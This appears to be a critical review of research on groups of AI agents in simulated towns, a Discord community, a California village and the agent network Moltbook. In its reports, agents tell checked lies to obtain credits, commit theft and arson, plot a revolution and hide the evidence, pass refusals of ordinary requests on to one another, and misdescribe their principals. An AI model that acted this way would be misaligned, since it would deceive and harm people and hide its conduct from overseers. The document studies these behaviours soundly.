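Even a simple comparison in the same study is hard to interpret. Hansen and colleagues credit the discussion round with helping agents coordinate, because under the selfish goal, agents picked the same job 21.0 times per run without it and 12.8 times with it. But talking uses energy, so more agents stayed active without the discussion, which left more of them to collide. In another version, larger models used no extra energy to talk, and all five agents survived to the end. These agents collided 19.2 times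 even though they had discussions. Most of the effect may therefore come from the number of active agents.

### Ten agents, fifteen days

Other projects have moved from small economies to whole towns. In 2024, the start-up Altera's Project Sid put over a thousand agents into the video game Minecraft. According to DeepTech's *AI治理一座城市，15天会发生什么？* (2026), the agents took up different trades, held markets and developed the beginnings of a religion. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergence World* that the simulation lasted four hours and used models from a single vendor.

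Their own world has only ten agents but runs for 15 days. It has more than 40 locations, uses New York's current weather, and provides access to news and the internet. Each agent has a name, a role, such as risk researcher or conflict mediator, and three kinds of memory: a record of events, a diary, and a file on its relationships with the others.

The agents can choose from more than 120 tools, which are actions the software carries out for them. Some tools work only in certain places. For example, an agent has to go to the town hall to vote and to the library to do research.

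Agents must plan to stay alive because their energy falls constantly and they die if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by presenting recent achievements to the other agents, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal them.

A short constitution sets out civic duties, and the prompts and tool descriptions warn agents that theft and violence are illegal. Any agent can propose a change, which passes if 70% of the agents support it. Passed proposals can add rules, move credits, and create or delete agents.

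Akkil and colleagues ran this world with five groups of agents. Four groups each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. The crime totals in the table come from Emergence AI's web article *Emergence World*, and the rest come from the paper. A crime is a successful punch, theft or arson. A confirmed lie is a false statement that the researchers could check against the world's records.

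| World | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 | A moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 5 |
| Grok | 0 of 10 | 183 | Few before the population died | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | None | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | The most of any world, about 55% in favour | 12 |

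Survival and good behaviour don't go together in these simulations. All ten Gemini agents survived in a town with hundreds of assaults, thefts and fires. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but all died within seven days because they didn't do what was needed to stay alive. Their deaths, like the overfishing in GovSim, look more like a failure of competence than of values.

Akkil and colleagues warn against ranking the models on the results in the table, and they make no causal claims about those results. They say that they chose cheaper models of comparable cost, but Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-range line, while "Flash", "Fast" and "mini" are the other companies' lighter versions. Grok also ran in a mode without reasoning. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run per world and say that several others gave the same broad picture, but they don't say how many.

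### Votes, lies and early warnings

The Claude world was the most orderly. On the first day its agents passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactivity, and by the end they had added 32 articles to the constitution. Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85% as rubber-stamping, so the Claude world's 98% approval rate suggests that its agents agreed to everything.

Some of that may result from the voting rule. A proposal passes automatically once six agents besides its author have voted for it, and the Claude agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal. Agents who would have voted against a popular proposal may often have been too late to do so.

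Those same agents told the largest number of confirmed lies. Typically, an agent with unspent credits announced that it had none and would soon shut down, then asked several others for one. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash read every action to find such lies, then checked its accusations against the records. The records confirmed only 12 of the 28 accusations in the mixed world. Gemini sometimes accused an agent of lying when the agent was truthfully reporting a theft.

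The number 18 is also higher than the number of separate incidents, because a false claim made to five agents counts five times. The Claude world's 29 accusations came from about six episodes. Eleven of the accusations concerned experiments in which agents openly planned to spread false claims and measure the reaction, and the researchers left these out of the 18.

In their audit of the mixed world, the researchers count an agent's mention of a resident called Lux as misinformation because Lux never existed. That classification looks doubtful. The agents had voted to create Lux, and another language model, which administers the town hall, had marked the proposal as implemented. Survivors also published a welcome letter. An agent that mentioned Lux may have believed the town hall's record.

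Akkil and colleagues also argue that the worlds diverged within the first week, so early monitoring might predict how a deployment will end. In two of the five worlds this is true almost by definition, because every agent was dead by then. The Claude world is evidence against the claim, because Gemini flagged nothing there until the tenth day and a one-week test would have recorded no crimes or lies. If anything, this is a better argument for long simulations than the one Akkil and colleagues make.

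Time doesn't fully explain why agents turned to crime. In September 2026, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reported the researchers' view that agents did so because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. But in the Grok world, one agent threw the first punch within hours. The victim hit back in the same minute, and within 90 minutes another agent had stolen credits.

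### Claude agents among other models

In its boldest claim about Emergence World, Emergence AI says that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when they lived with other models. It suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, which Akkil and colleagues call "normative drift".

Of the two Claude agents in the mixed world, Lovely committed no violations and Kade committed three in 4,122 actions, all on the tenth day. By then Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade's violations were one threat against Flora and two thefts of its credits. By the paper's definition of a crime, only the thefts should count.

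This single episode of retaliation by one agent is weak evidence that Claude agents learn bad norms. The Kade in the all-Claude world had the same role and committed no violations, but nobody there had burned down its house. It took 1,826 actions, and at the mixed-world rate we would expect only one or two violations in that many. The absence of violations by any of the ten agents in the all-Claude world is stronger evidence that the other agents around them made a difference. But it can't show whether the mixed-world Kade's standards had shifted, or whether a Claude agent would have responded to arson the same way on the first day.

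The Grok agents changed far more. Violations fell from 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok world to 0.4% in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbours restrained them. Retaliation would be a simpler explanation and would fit both models. In the all-Grok world, one punch led to another, and agents that retaliate will fight less if their neighbours don't hit back.

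Each role in the mixed world also belonged to only one model, so the effects of role and model are hard to separate. Flora and Mira, two of the three Gemini agents, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown. The third committed only three, although its role was to provoke conflict, so an average for Gemini hides how much the agents differed.

The paper reports 237 violations in the mixed world, which doesn't match Emergence AI's total of 352 crimes, and it attributes 28 fires to Flora in one place and 56 in another. Crime in this world rose steeply and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues see as a possible sign of restraint. Emergence AI's article gives a simpler explanation, that crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died.

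After relations in the town broke down, the agent Mira cast the deciding vote for its own deletion and described this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Emergence AI presents this as a milestone for research on groups of agents. But the designers had built in the option to delete agents by vote, and a diary entry from a model playing a character is weak evidence of why the model voted that way.

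### Harm and the actions on offer

An agent in a simulation can only do what the program allows. Emergence World has tools for punching, stealing and arson because its designers wanted to create moral dilemmas and see how agents would respond. The crime totals therefore depend on which tools the designers offered and how they described them.

The agents received mixed messages. Every turn, they read in the prompt that they could raise their influence by physically asserting dominance, such as by punching, and then that violence is criminal. The arson tool came with advice to use it only if the character is "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The intelligence specialist was told to take what it could, and the conflict mediator to use physical confrontations.

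All the single-model worlds had the same tools, prompts and roles, and only the Claude agents never committed any of these crimes. So the models responded differently to the same suggestion of crime. But the number of crimes is weak evidence of how often these models would assault or rob anyone in a world where nothing suggested it. Li and Tao's warning about the influence of a simulation's rules applies fully here.

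Agents don't always use a harmful action when one is available. In one version of the Energy Society, Hansen and colleagues let agents spend 10 energy to sabotage a job so that nobody could earn anything from it. Only one agent, running on Qwen3-8B, did so, four times across all runs and always under the selfish goal. Sabotage took little energy, but it brought the saboteur no direct reward. In CIVA, where a successful attack brought a large reward and a failed one carried no penalty, agents that valued power often betrayed each other. The reward for a harmful action may therefore matter as much as its availability, but this is only a plausible reading because the two studies also differ in their models and prompts. Testing it would require changing only the payoff of one harmful action in one world.

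Removing the harmful tools would not make a population harmless either, because agents can also do harm through ordinary messages, which a count of punches and fires would miss. The Claude agents lied in such messages. In the Energy Society, agents with the selfish goal more often advised several others to take the same job, which would split the reward between them, while avoiding that job themselves.

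Akkil and colleagues recommend software that checks each action and blocks any that fail, because a prompt that forbids arson works only if the model complies. Emergence AI goes further and argues that future autonomous systems must be built on formally verified safety, meaning mathematical proof that certain actions can't occur. According to DeepTech, the company makes agents for businesses, which gives it a commercial interest in how people think agents should be built. The advice may well be sound, but the experiment didn't test it, because agents could commit arson in all five worlds.

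## What have people learned by bringing their own agents to a shared space?

The agents in Emergence World could burn down a library because the designers had given them a tool for arson. In a participant-driven sandbox, outsiders bring or instruct the agents and sometimes build new things for them to do.

### A religion in a space game

SpaceMolt is a text-only online space game in which every player is an AI agent. The developers run the game and write its quests, but people bring their own agents. Each owner chooses an agent, registers an account, tells the agent to join, and then either coaches it or leaves it alone. About 700 agents were playing when Gizmodo published *‘Players’ of an MMORPG for AI Agents Spontaneously Generated Their Own Religion*.

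One quest concerned an unexplained artefact in a distant star system and needed a total of at least 20 players over its whole course. The agents apparently took this to mean 20 players at once. They combined this mistake with another agent's story about the quest and created the Cult of the Signal, a religion based on gathering at the artefact in large numbers.

It's hard to imagine anyone writing a test for a cult among agents, and the developers said they hadn't designed for one. But as Gizmodo notes, owners can coach their agents, so a person may have helped create the cult. We can't tell from the forum posts without also seeing the owners' private instructions.

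Advocates of open sandboxes accept this loss of control because they think fixed tests miss too much. The developer of Act I, a chat community from 2024, argued in a proposal on the charitable funding site Manifund that most evaluations create "contrived and sanitized scenarios" unlike the places where AI systems will act. Edge City, the organiser of a temporary village in California, argues instead in *The Agent Village Experiment at Edge Esmeralda 2026* (2026) that the agents in most multi-agent research don't belong to anyone, while the village's agents would act for people who eat together and have to live with the results for weeks.

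Both arguments are about discovery, for which a single well-documented episode can be enough because it proves that something can happen. Learning how often it happens, or why, takes much more evidence.

### Act I: people and models in the same chat

Act I ran on the chat platform Discord. The project's developer, who goes by ampdot, wanted to learn what behaviour to expect when many independently controlled AI systems interact, and to develop better ways for people and models to cooperate. People and models were meant to be equal members. Any of them could start a conversation, choose whom to answer, or leave.

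The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. Other agents played characters, such as the historical figure François Arago, and most of these ran on the base version of Llama 405B. A base model has not been trained to act as an assistant, so it continues whatever text it is given.

The community was invitation-only and had roughly 20 to 30 members, three or four of whom were typically active on a given day. Members could propose new agents, and ampdot was training one member, the pseudonymous writer janus, to build and modify agents without help. The community could therefore change its population of agents during the experiment.

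Anthropic and OpenAI gave free access to their models through research programmes, but using other models cost about $1,500 a month, which ampdot was paying by credit card. The proposal asked for $3,000 to keep Act I going past mid-September 2024. With $30,000, ampdot would have rented hardware to study the models' internals, and with $60,000, ampdot would have bought enough hardware to host the Llama base model.

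The proposal reports several episodes:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused requests, and other agents in the channel began to refuse too. Some agents whose safety training users had already bypassed went the other way, and became harder to discourage after they had read Sonnet's refusals and commented on them.
- Agents running on Claude Opus treated each other as parts of a single collective. They had different names and prompts, and nobody had told them that they shared a model.
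- Llama 405B Instruct fell into producing apparently random text. The Arago agent called on Opus, which brought Llama back to coherence.

The proposal presents the third episode as evidence that different models can cooperate to keep each other coherent. A more ordinary explanation is that a language model continues the text in front of it, so it is likely to produce more nonsense when that text is full of its own nonsense. Sensible messages from any source, including a person, might have had the same effect. Llama may not have needed help, because the proposal also describes another time when it recovered without any.

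Testing this would be easy. A researcher could take the conversation up to the moment when Opus stepped in, let Llama continue it a hundred times with Opus's messages and a hundred times without, and count the recoveries in each set. The same method would work for studying the spread of refusals.

Every conversation in Act I also included people. According to the proposal, the models never ran unattended. This was sensible for safety and cost, but it means a human message might have prompted any of these episodes.

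The proposal's evidence is mainly links to individual conversations and posts, with no count of how often anything happened. When a commenter asked about its value to the wider community, ampdot pointed to two posts with 240,000 and 120,000 views. One was about AIs developing their own culture, and the other was about AIs that plotted a revolution and then tried to hide the evidence. People are much more likely to post about strange episodes like these than about ordinary chat, so the posts don't show how typical such episodes are.

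Ivan Vendrov, who later helped lead the village experiment in California, called Act I one of the most interesting lines of research, but he found its progress hard to follow and asked for proper write-ups. The Act I proposal lists failure to share insights with other researchers as the main risk, and says the behaviours might not carry over to the next generation of models. The models in these episodes date from 2024, so the episodes are best read as suggestions of what to look for in newer ones.

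### A village with 239 agents

Edge Esmeralda is a month-long temporary village in Healdsburg, California, with talks, shared meals, workshops and projects. From 30 May to 27 June 2026, Edge City, which organises the village, and the Cosmos Institute, which funds and teaches people who build AI, offered a personal agent to everyone staying more than a day. By the end there were 239 agents, according to the Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*.

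The organisers supplied most of these agents ready-made. Each ran on Hermes, an open-source program, with its own memory and access to the village calendar, the directory of residents and a store of knowledge from the talks. Residents talked to their agents through the messaging app Telegram. According to Edge City's *Agent Village Experiment* (2026), a set of slides for new residents, each agent came with $25 of credit for model use. Residents could also connect an agent they already had.

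Participants exercised control through what they told the agents and what they added to the system. The code was open, and residents built a public forum, games and shared virtual worlds. About twenty wrote rules for how their agents should negotiate, though the organisers had not explicitly suggested doing so.

The negotiations were a way to introduce people to each other. A resident might tell their agent that they wanted a co-founder, or a home for a large dog. A service run by the company Index Network stored this wish, compared it with other residents' profiles and wishes, and identified possible matches. The two residents' agents then discussed each match. An agent could ask a question, demand evidence for a claim, propose a different reason to meet, or refuse. If both agents agreed, the service told the two people, who decided for themselves whether to meet.

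| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes that residents told their agents | 505 | |
| Possible connections found | 9,688 | |
| Opportunities shown to people | 572 | 5.9% |
| Opportunities accepted, with a chat started | 147 | 25.7% |

Only 1.5% of the possible connections led to a conversation, but the agents' job was to filter, so a low rate is not in itself a failure. Of 11,593 negotiation sessions, 82% ended within two exchanges, and the median session that led to an accepted connection lasted 4.9 seconds. People took much longer, with a median of 20 hours between the discovery of a match and the second person accepting it.

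The figures don't show whether the agents filtered well, because residents accepted about a quarter of the matches they saw but never saw the other 9,116 possibilities. Index could have tested this by mixing in a few unlabeled matches that the agents had rejected and comparing how often people accepted each kind. Equal acceptance rates would have meant that the negotiation didn't improve the selection.

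It is also unclear what came of the 147 conversations. Edge City had written beforehand that the harder question was whether new connections would go beyond a polite exchange. Cosmos Institute reports some encouraging stories, including one about two people who found they shared a very unusual hobby, but still lists the usefulness of agent-led introductions as one of the questions for next time.

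An unplanned episode shows the appeal of the open format, since a study of one-to-one matching would not have been designed to look for it. A resident told their agent that they would love to organise a trip to the coast, an hour's drive away. Other residents heard about the idea in private chats with their own agents, and one of them created a group and announced it on the village's Telegram channel.

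### A constitution and ten thousand dollars

On the resident-built forum, Agent Commons, agents introduced themselves, replied to one another and worked on a "living constitution". They had written 469 posts by the time the village closed. Cosmos Institute sees this as agents starting to build a political community, but doesn't say what the constitution contained or whether any agent changed its behaviour because of it. The number of posts measures only activity, since language models on a forum will produce plenty of text whether or not it has any effect.

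The community fund had clearer consequences. Residents used a system called Simocracy to create 82 "Sims", AI personas meant to represent them in funding decisions. According to *What Can My Agent Do?*, Edge City's guide for residents, making a Sim took a five-minute interview. The Sims then judged 35 proposals in ten rounds of $1,000 each.

In every round, each participating Sim evaluated the proposals independently. It wrote out its reasoning and drew a curve showing how much value it expected each additional amount of money to add. For instance, a Sim might rate the first $200 for 3D-printer filament highly and the next $200 at almost nothing, because the workshop needs only a limited amount. An optimisation program combined the curves into that round's allocation. The $10,000 went to, among other things, printer filament, a sauna, a fellowship, a trauma-imaging study and a bucket hat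 made from recycled fishing nets.

The owners had helped write their Sims' values and could read the Sims' reasoning, but they didn't confirm the final allocation before the system recorded it. One owner said that their Sim voted much as they would have. Another liked theirs but corrected one of its votes. Two remarks aren't enough to show how faithfully 82 Sims represented their owners. The organisers could easily have tested this by asking every owner to fill in the same curves and comparing the resulting allocation with the Sims' allocation.

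Cosmos Institute concludes that people need ways to authorise, inspect and withdraw decisions made in their name. It also worries that people may be better represented but read fewer proposals, hear fewer opposing arguments and change their minds less often. Even a perfectly accurate Sim would not remove that worry, since a person who hadn't thought about the proposals might have no considered view for it to represent.

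### Did well-behaved agents add up to a badly behaved group?

Agents made mistakes about their principals from the start. An early tester found the setup smooth, then discovered that the agent had invented a summary of them. Agents also credited their principals with ideas the principals had never had. Some of these errors may have come from researching the wrong person. The onboarding slides advise residents to give their full name because an agent will "happily research the wrong one".

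The organisers at Cosmos Institute say that individual alignment "did not automatically produce collective alignment", meaning that agents which served their own principals faithfully could still cause trouble for the village. As evidence, they report that agents used up the shared supply of model credits and that residents had more promising connections than they could handle.

In GovSim, agents decided how much to fish and emptied the lake because each took too much. The village's credits also ran out, but Cosmos Institute doesn't say whether the village's agents could see the remaining credit or choose to use less. If they couldn't, running out was a budgeting problem.

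The organisers' default settings may also have used up much of the credit. The agents processed 17.5 billion tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure use, while residents sent them 4,866 recorded messages. That is about 3.6 million tokens per message. An agent uses many tokens rereading its instructions and stored material each time it acts, but the agents also worked without being asked. By default, each sent a morning brief, an afternoon summary of connections and an evening question. If half of the agents had done this for two weeks, they would have sent about 5,000 automatic messages, more than residents sent in the whole month.

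The evidence for overload comes largely from Vendrov's notes on the opening week. His schedule overflowed, and after one talk four or five people asked to meet him. That can happen at a lively conference without agents. Index showed people 572 opportunities in total. Even if each one took up two people's time, that is fewer than five per agent over the month. A few popular residents may have received far more, but the average doesn't suggest that introductions overwhelmed the village.

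The organisers also report no tests of agents on their own, so no one established that the agents were individually aligned, and some agents reportedly misdescribed their principals. The general point is surely right, since a finite resource can run out even if everyone who draws on it means well. The village illustrates this but adds little evidence for it.

A comparison group would have helped. The organisers could have drawn lots to decide who got an agent in the first week and who waited until the second. If the residents with agents then reported more meetings and fuller schedules, the agents would be the likely cause. Edge City had planned to compare people whose agents were active with people whose agents were inactive, but that comparison is weaker because sociable people may use their agents more and would have met more people anyway.

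Assigning agents by lottery would still miss part of their collective effect, because they also affect residents who don't have one. Those residents hear from people whose agents suggested they meet, and they live in a village where agents spend the common fund. To measure the effect on a whole community, researchers would have to compare villages, or switch the matching service on and off from week to week. They could also give some villages a common pool of credits and others a fixed allowance for each agent.

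The organisers propose to partly address this by comparing activities led by people, activities led by agents with human confirmation, and a mixture. They would also like to compare three arrangements of agents: personal agents that deal with each other directly, a central coordinator, and a layered system in which some agents oversee others. The second comparison bears more directly on the claim about collective alignment, because it would change how the agents are connected.

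### Who took part, and who told the story

Edge Esmeralda is an unusual village because its residents chose to spend days or weeks among people who like trying new technology. Edge City advertises these "willing participants" to anyone who wants to run an experiment. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* offered a small number of free tickets to people in the institute's network. Edge City planned for more than 500 attendees, and the newsletter Nodes Digest reported that over 800 were expected, so the 239 agents probably covered fewer than half of them. The people with agents were therefore selected twice, first by attending and then by claiming an agent.

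Having enthusiasts as participants may help discovery, because they try more things. Ordinary townspeople probably wouldn't have built a forum and several virtual worlds for their agents in a month. Who took part matters much more when estimating how useful or tolerable agents would be elsewhere. People who enjoy experimental software may forgive an agent that invents facts about them, and people who came to meet strangers are more likely to accept an introduction.

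Vendrov, Timour Kosters of Edge City and Harry Law of the Cosmos Institute led the experiment and also wrote the report on it, which ends with an appeal for funders and partners for the next one. The figures on introductions come from Index Network, whose product made the introductions. Index also classified the connections people sought, and the claim that 67% of them crossed backgrounds or social circles is based on that classification.

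The organisers openly report much that went wrong, including a live demonstration that failed on stage when dozens of people tried to create agents at once. The bigger problem with self-reporting is what they leave out. Before the village opened, Edge City published its predictions so it could "be wrong in public", and promised formally registered hypotheses, surveys before and after, and a data set. It expected some agents to collude against outsiders, manipulate decisions or misrepresent their principals' values in negotiations.

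The July report doesn't review these predictions. It includes no survey results and doesn't say whether anyone searched the negotiation logs for collusion. The lack of any reported collusion is only weak evidence that none occurred, because a few bad bargains could easily go unnoticed in 11,593 sessions. The forecast that people would hand over practical tasks sooner than relationships has more support, since residents at first mainly asked about dinner, bicycles and the schedule, but the report gives no measurements to back this up.

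Outsiders can see more of AI Village, a separate project. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich), an outside observer describes following its daily runs. Researchers can also apply for access to AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*.

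## How much of what agents do on public networks comes from their owners?

The organisers at the Edge Esmeralda village supplied most of its agents and knew whom each one served. The social network Moltbook has had far more agents, but outsiders know much less about the people behind them. Its most famous posts announced a new religion and declared humanity obsolete. What we can learn about AI from such posts depends partly on whether a person asked for them.

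### How an agent joins and posts

Moltbook, a site resembling the discussion forum Reddit, opened in late January 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta Platforms to acquire AI social network Moltbook for Agentic AI chops*, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht created it in a weekend by prompting an AI to write the code. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts, and people are only supposed to watch.

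Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal assistants. An owner gives the agent a sign-up link, and the agent registers itself. A timer called the heartbeat then wakes it, typically at intervals of four hours or more. Each time, the agent fetches the site's current instructions, reads some posts, decides whether to post or comment, and goes dormant again. Its owner can also tell it to post at any time.

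The site's own figures greatly overstate how many independent participants it had. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, or 88 agents per owner. Many registered agents also never posted. Li found 55,932 that had posted or commented by 10 February.

Wiz could count the owners because Moltbook had left its database open. The database also exposed the keys that agents use to log in, so anyone who found them could post as any agent. Moltbook went offline, fixed the fault and reset the keys.

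In March 2026 Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook, which by then claimed about 2.8 million agents, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions* quotes a Meta executive, Vishal Shah, as saying that existing users could continue using the site for now. He also praised its registry, which ties each agent to a human owner. Such a registry doesn't show whether the owner wrote a particular post.

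### Did the agents change each other?

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for lasting influence in 290,251 posts from the site's first two weeks. They turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

To test whether agents learn from votes, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent and found the average position of the three with the best scores and of the three with the worst. They then checked where the agent's next ten posts lay:

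$$NP = [d(next, worst) - d(now, worst)] - [d(next, best) - d(now, best)]$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two average positions, and "now" is the average of the current ten posts. Suppose an agent's posts about memory do well and its posts about cryptocurrency do badly. If it then writes more about memory, net progress ($NP$) is positive. Some movement will happen by chance, so the researchers also shuffled the scores among the ten posts and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results were almost identical, and both centred on zero.

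A second test compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. On average, the agent's later posts were no closer in meaning to that post than its earlier ones, and the results were similar for random posts from the same day that it had not commented on. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations.

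These tests are careful, but they cover only the busiest agents. The vote test needs at least 20 posts from an agent, and the average author in the data had written about seven. The tests would also miss an agent that adopted a single idea without changing its usual subjects.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyse a month of data on 148,335 agents and reach a different conclusion, that agents, like people, "respond strongly to social rewards". The two teams disagree mainly because they measured different things. Li and colleagues asked whether the content of posts moved towards what had earned votes, while Feng and colleagues measured how much agents posted, using the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share averaged about 60% for the agents with the most approval and about 35% for those in the middle of the ranking.

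This measure can produce such a pattern even if votes have no effect. If an agent's best post is equally likely to be any of its $n$ posts, the expected share of its posts that come after it is $(n-1)/2n$. That is 33% for an agent with three posts and 45% for one with ten. Less popular agents tend to post less, so we would expect their shares to be lower. This doesn't explain the 60% share among the most popular agents, but they may have had their biggest success early, when the site was attracting the most attention.

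Feng and colleagues found that 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts that were less similar to their public self-description after their most upvoted post than before it. But the same study found that this similarity declines over an agent's first week anyway, so a drop after any given date is not surprising. In addition, 57.2% of posts in the data set were strings of code for creating a crypto token, and 356,389 of these appeared on 9 February alone. An agent that began posting these strings after its most upvoted post would seem to have drifted from its persona because of the votes.

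The comparison with shuffled scores is therefore better evidence on whether votes change what agents write. Feng and colleagues are more convincing about short-term reactions. They found 886 posts discussing the token craze in communities devoted to other subjects, and about a third were complaints. But an agent can complain about spam it has just read and still post the same things as before the next day.

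### What the agents had in front of them

In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why reactions are quick but little changes lastingly. They analysed 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments by 47,379 agents. Of the posts with substantial content, 28% were about science and technology and 23% about economics and finance. Agents' discussions of themselves as AI made up about a tenth of the topics but a fifth of the posts.

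The comments had much less substance. The researchers classed 62.3% as low in substance, such as greetings, advertising and generic agreement, although this includes 14.4% that their software couldn't assign to a topic. Almost 95% of comments replied directly to a post, so few conversations went beyond a first reply.

They then inspected everything that one OpenClaw agent, Corvus, sends to its model before writing. This input begins with about 25,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and personal files. A typical post that the agent reads is 200 tokens, less than 1% of the total. Unless the agent decides to save what it reads, the post is no longer in the input at the next heartbeat.

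The fixed text explains some of the most dramatic content. Agents read in one file that they wake up "fresh" each session and that their files are their memory, so it's not surprising that they write about losing their memories. At every heartbeat, they also download a file from Moltbook with instructions to "upvote generously" and to put engagement ahead of creating posts. These instructions may help explain why *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) found so few arguments. Somebody challenged the gossip in 21.3% of the threads containing it on Moltbook, compared with 65.1% on PTT, a Taiwanese forum for people.

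Dube and colleagues go too far if they take a post's small share of the input as a measure of its influence, since a short question at the end of a long document can determine the whole answer. They also inspected only one agent and did not test whether changing its files changed its posts. But they identify a source of posts other than the owner and the agent, namely the developers who write the default files and the site's instructions.

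### Telling owners from agents by their timing

An owner can write a post word for word, ask the agent for a post on some subject, give it a persona and let it run, or leave it on the default settings. In all four cases, readers see only a post under the agent's name. Li (a different researcher from the two on the earlier team) tried to tell these cases apart by when the posts appeared. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, and an owner who steps in will make the intervals less regular.

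The test has four steps:

1. Take every agent with at least five posts and list the times of its posts. Leave out comments, because an agent can reply immediately when somebody mentions it.
2. Calculate the intervals between posts, and drop any shorter than a second as duplicates.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the intervals by their mean. The result is the coefficient of variation, or CoV.
4. Classify the agent as autonomous if the CoV is below 0.5, as human-influenced if it is above 1, and as unclear in between.

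An agent that posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.1. One with intervals of 12 minutes, 18 minutes, 20 hours and 3.5 hours has a CoV well above 1.

Only 9,838 agents, 18% of those in the data, had posted often enough for the test. Li classified 15.3% of them as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. Li then searched for the earliest post on each of six subjects that had made headlines, checked its author's posting rhythm, and compared how common the subject was before and after the shutdown.

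| Subject | Rhythm of the first author | Fall in frequency after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humanity | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook |
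| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

Li emphasises that none of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the first authors had a known posting rhythm, and four agents drawn at random from all those Li classified would include no autonomous agent 51% of the time ($0.847^4$), so this result is weak evidence. The earliest post containing a keyword may also have nothing to do with the posts that became famous. For example, the first "consciousness" post was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

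The fall in frequency could also have more than one cause. Li takes it to mean that people had to keep these subjects going, since owners had to reconnect their agents after the shutdown. But fashions on social networks fade anyway, and Li attributes the steep fall in talk of "my human" to something else, a disruption of the site's own suggestions.

### How often could the timing test be wrong?

An agent can post irregularly without its owner's involvement. For example, an agent that wakes every four hours but posts only when it finds something to say might post at intervals of 4, 4, 28 and 4 hours. Its CoV would be just over 1, and the test would classify it as human-influenced.

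The shutdown could cause the same error on a large scale, and Li describes no correction for it. According to the times Li gives, the site was offline for about 68 hours. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, except for one 68-hour gap among its eleven intervals, would have a CoV close to 2. Li classified 47.9% and 39.3% of agents as autonomous in two shorter periods after the restart, compared with 15.3% over the full two weeks. We would expect this if long gaps distort the overall figure, although the share was only 9.2% in the period just before the restart.

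Li's main check on the method also depends on the shutdown, and the account of the shutdown is inconsistent. Li gives its length as 44 hours, which doesn't fit the stated times, and Li and colleagues' data show almost 20,000 active agents on a day when the site was supposedly offline. Li also says in one place that human-influenced agents came back first and in another that heartbeat-driven agents did. The check seems to confirm the method whichever group returned first, so it is weak evidence that the method works.

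The opposite error is also possible, because a person can direct an agent that posts on a perfectly regular schedule. Li found four accounts that had produced 32% of all comments in the early data, almost all on a single day. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Somebody had evidently automated them, but they were not acting independently. Similarly, an owner can write a persona obsessed with revolution and then leave the heartbeat to prompt the agent on schedule. The timing test would miss this influence because it can only detect owners who interrupt the schedule.

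Direct evidence about individual posts is more convincing. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026) reports that Eudaemon_0, a popular agent that alarmed people by campaigning for encrypted messaging between agents, was recommending its owner's app. But the owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism says it did so "while I slept". People were probably behind many of the famous posts, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

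*The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research showing that activity peaks during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people often trigger the posts. But OpenClaw can run on an owner's laptop, where the agent stops when the laptop is closed, so activity could follow the owners' hours even when they don't trigger the posts.

### Do agents take after their owners?

An owner may influence an agent's habits without requesting anything. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) compares 10,659 agents with their owners' accounts on X (formerly Twitter), using 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled random users. The resemblance could come from deliberate instructions or from everyday use, in which an agent picks up its owner's interests and language.

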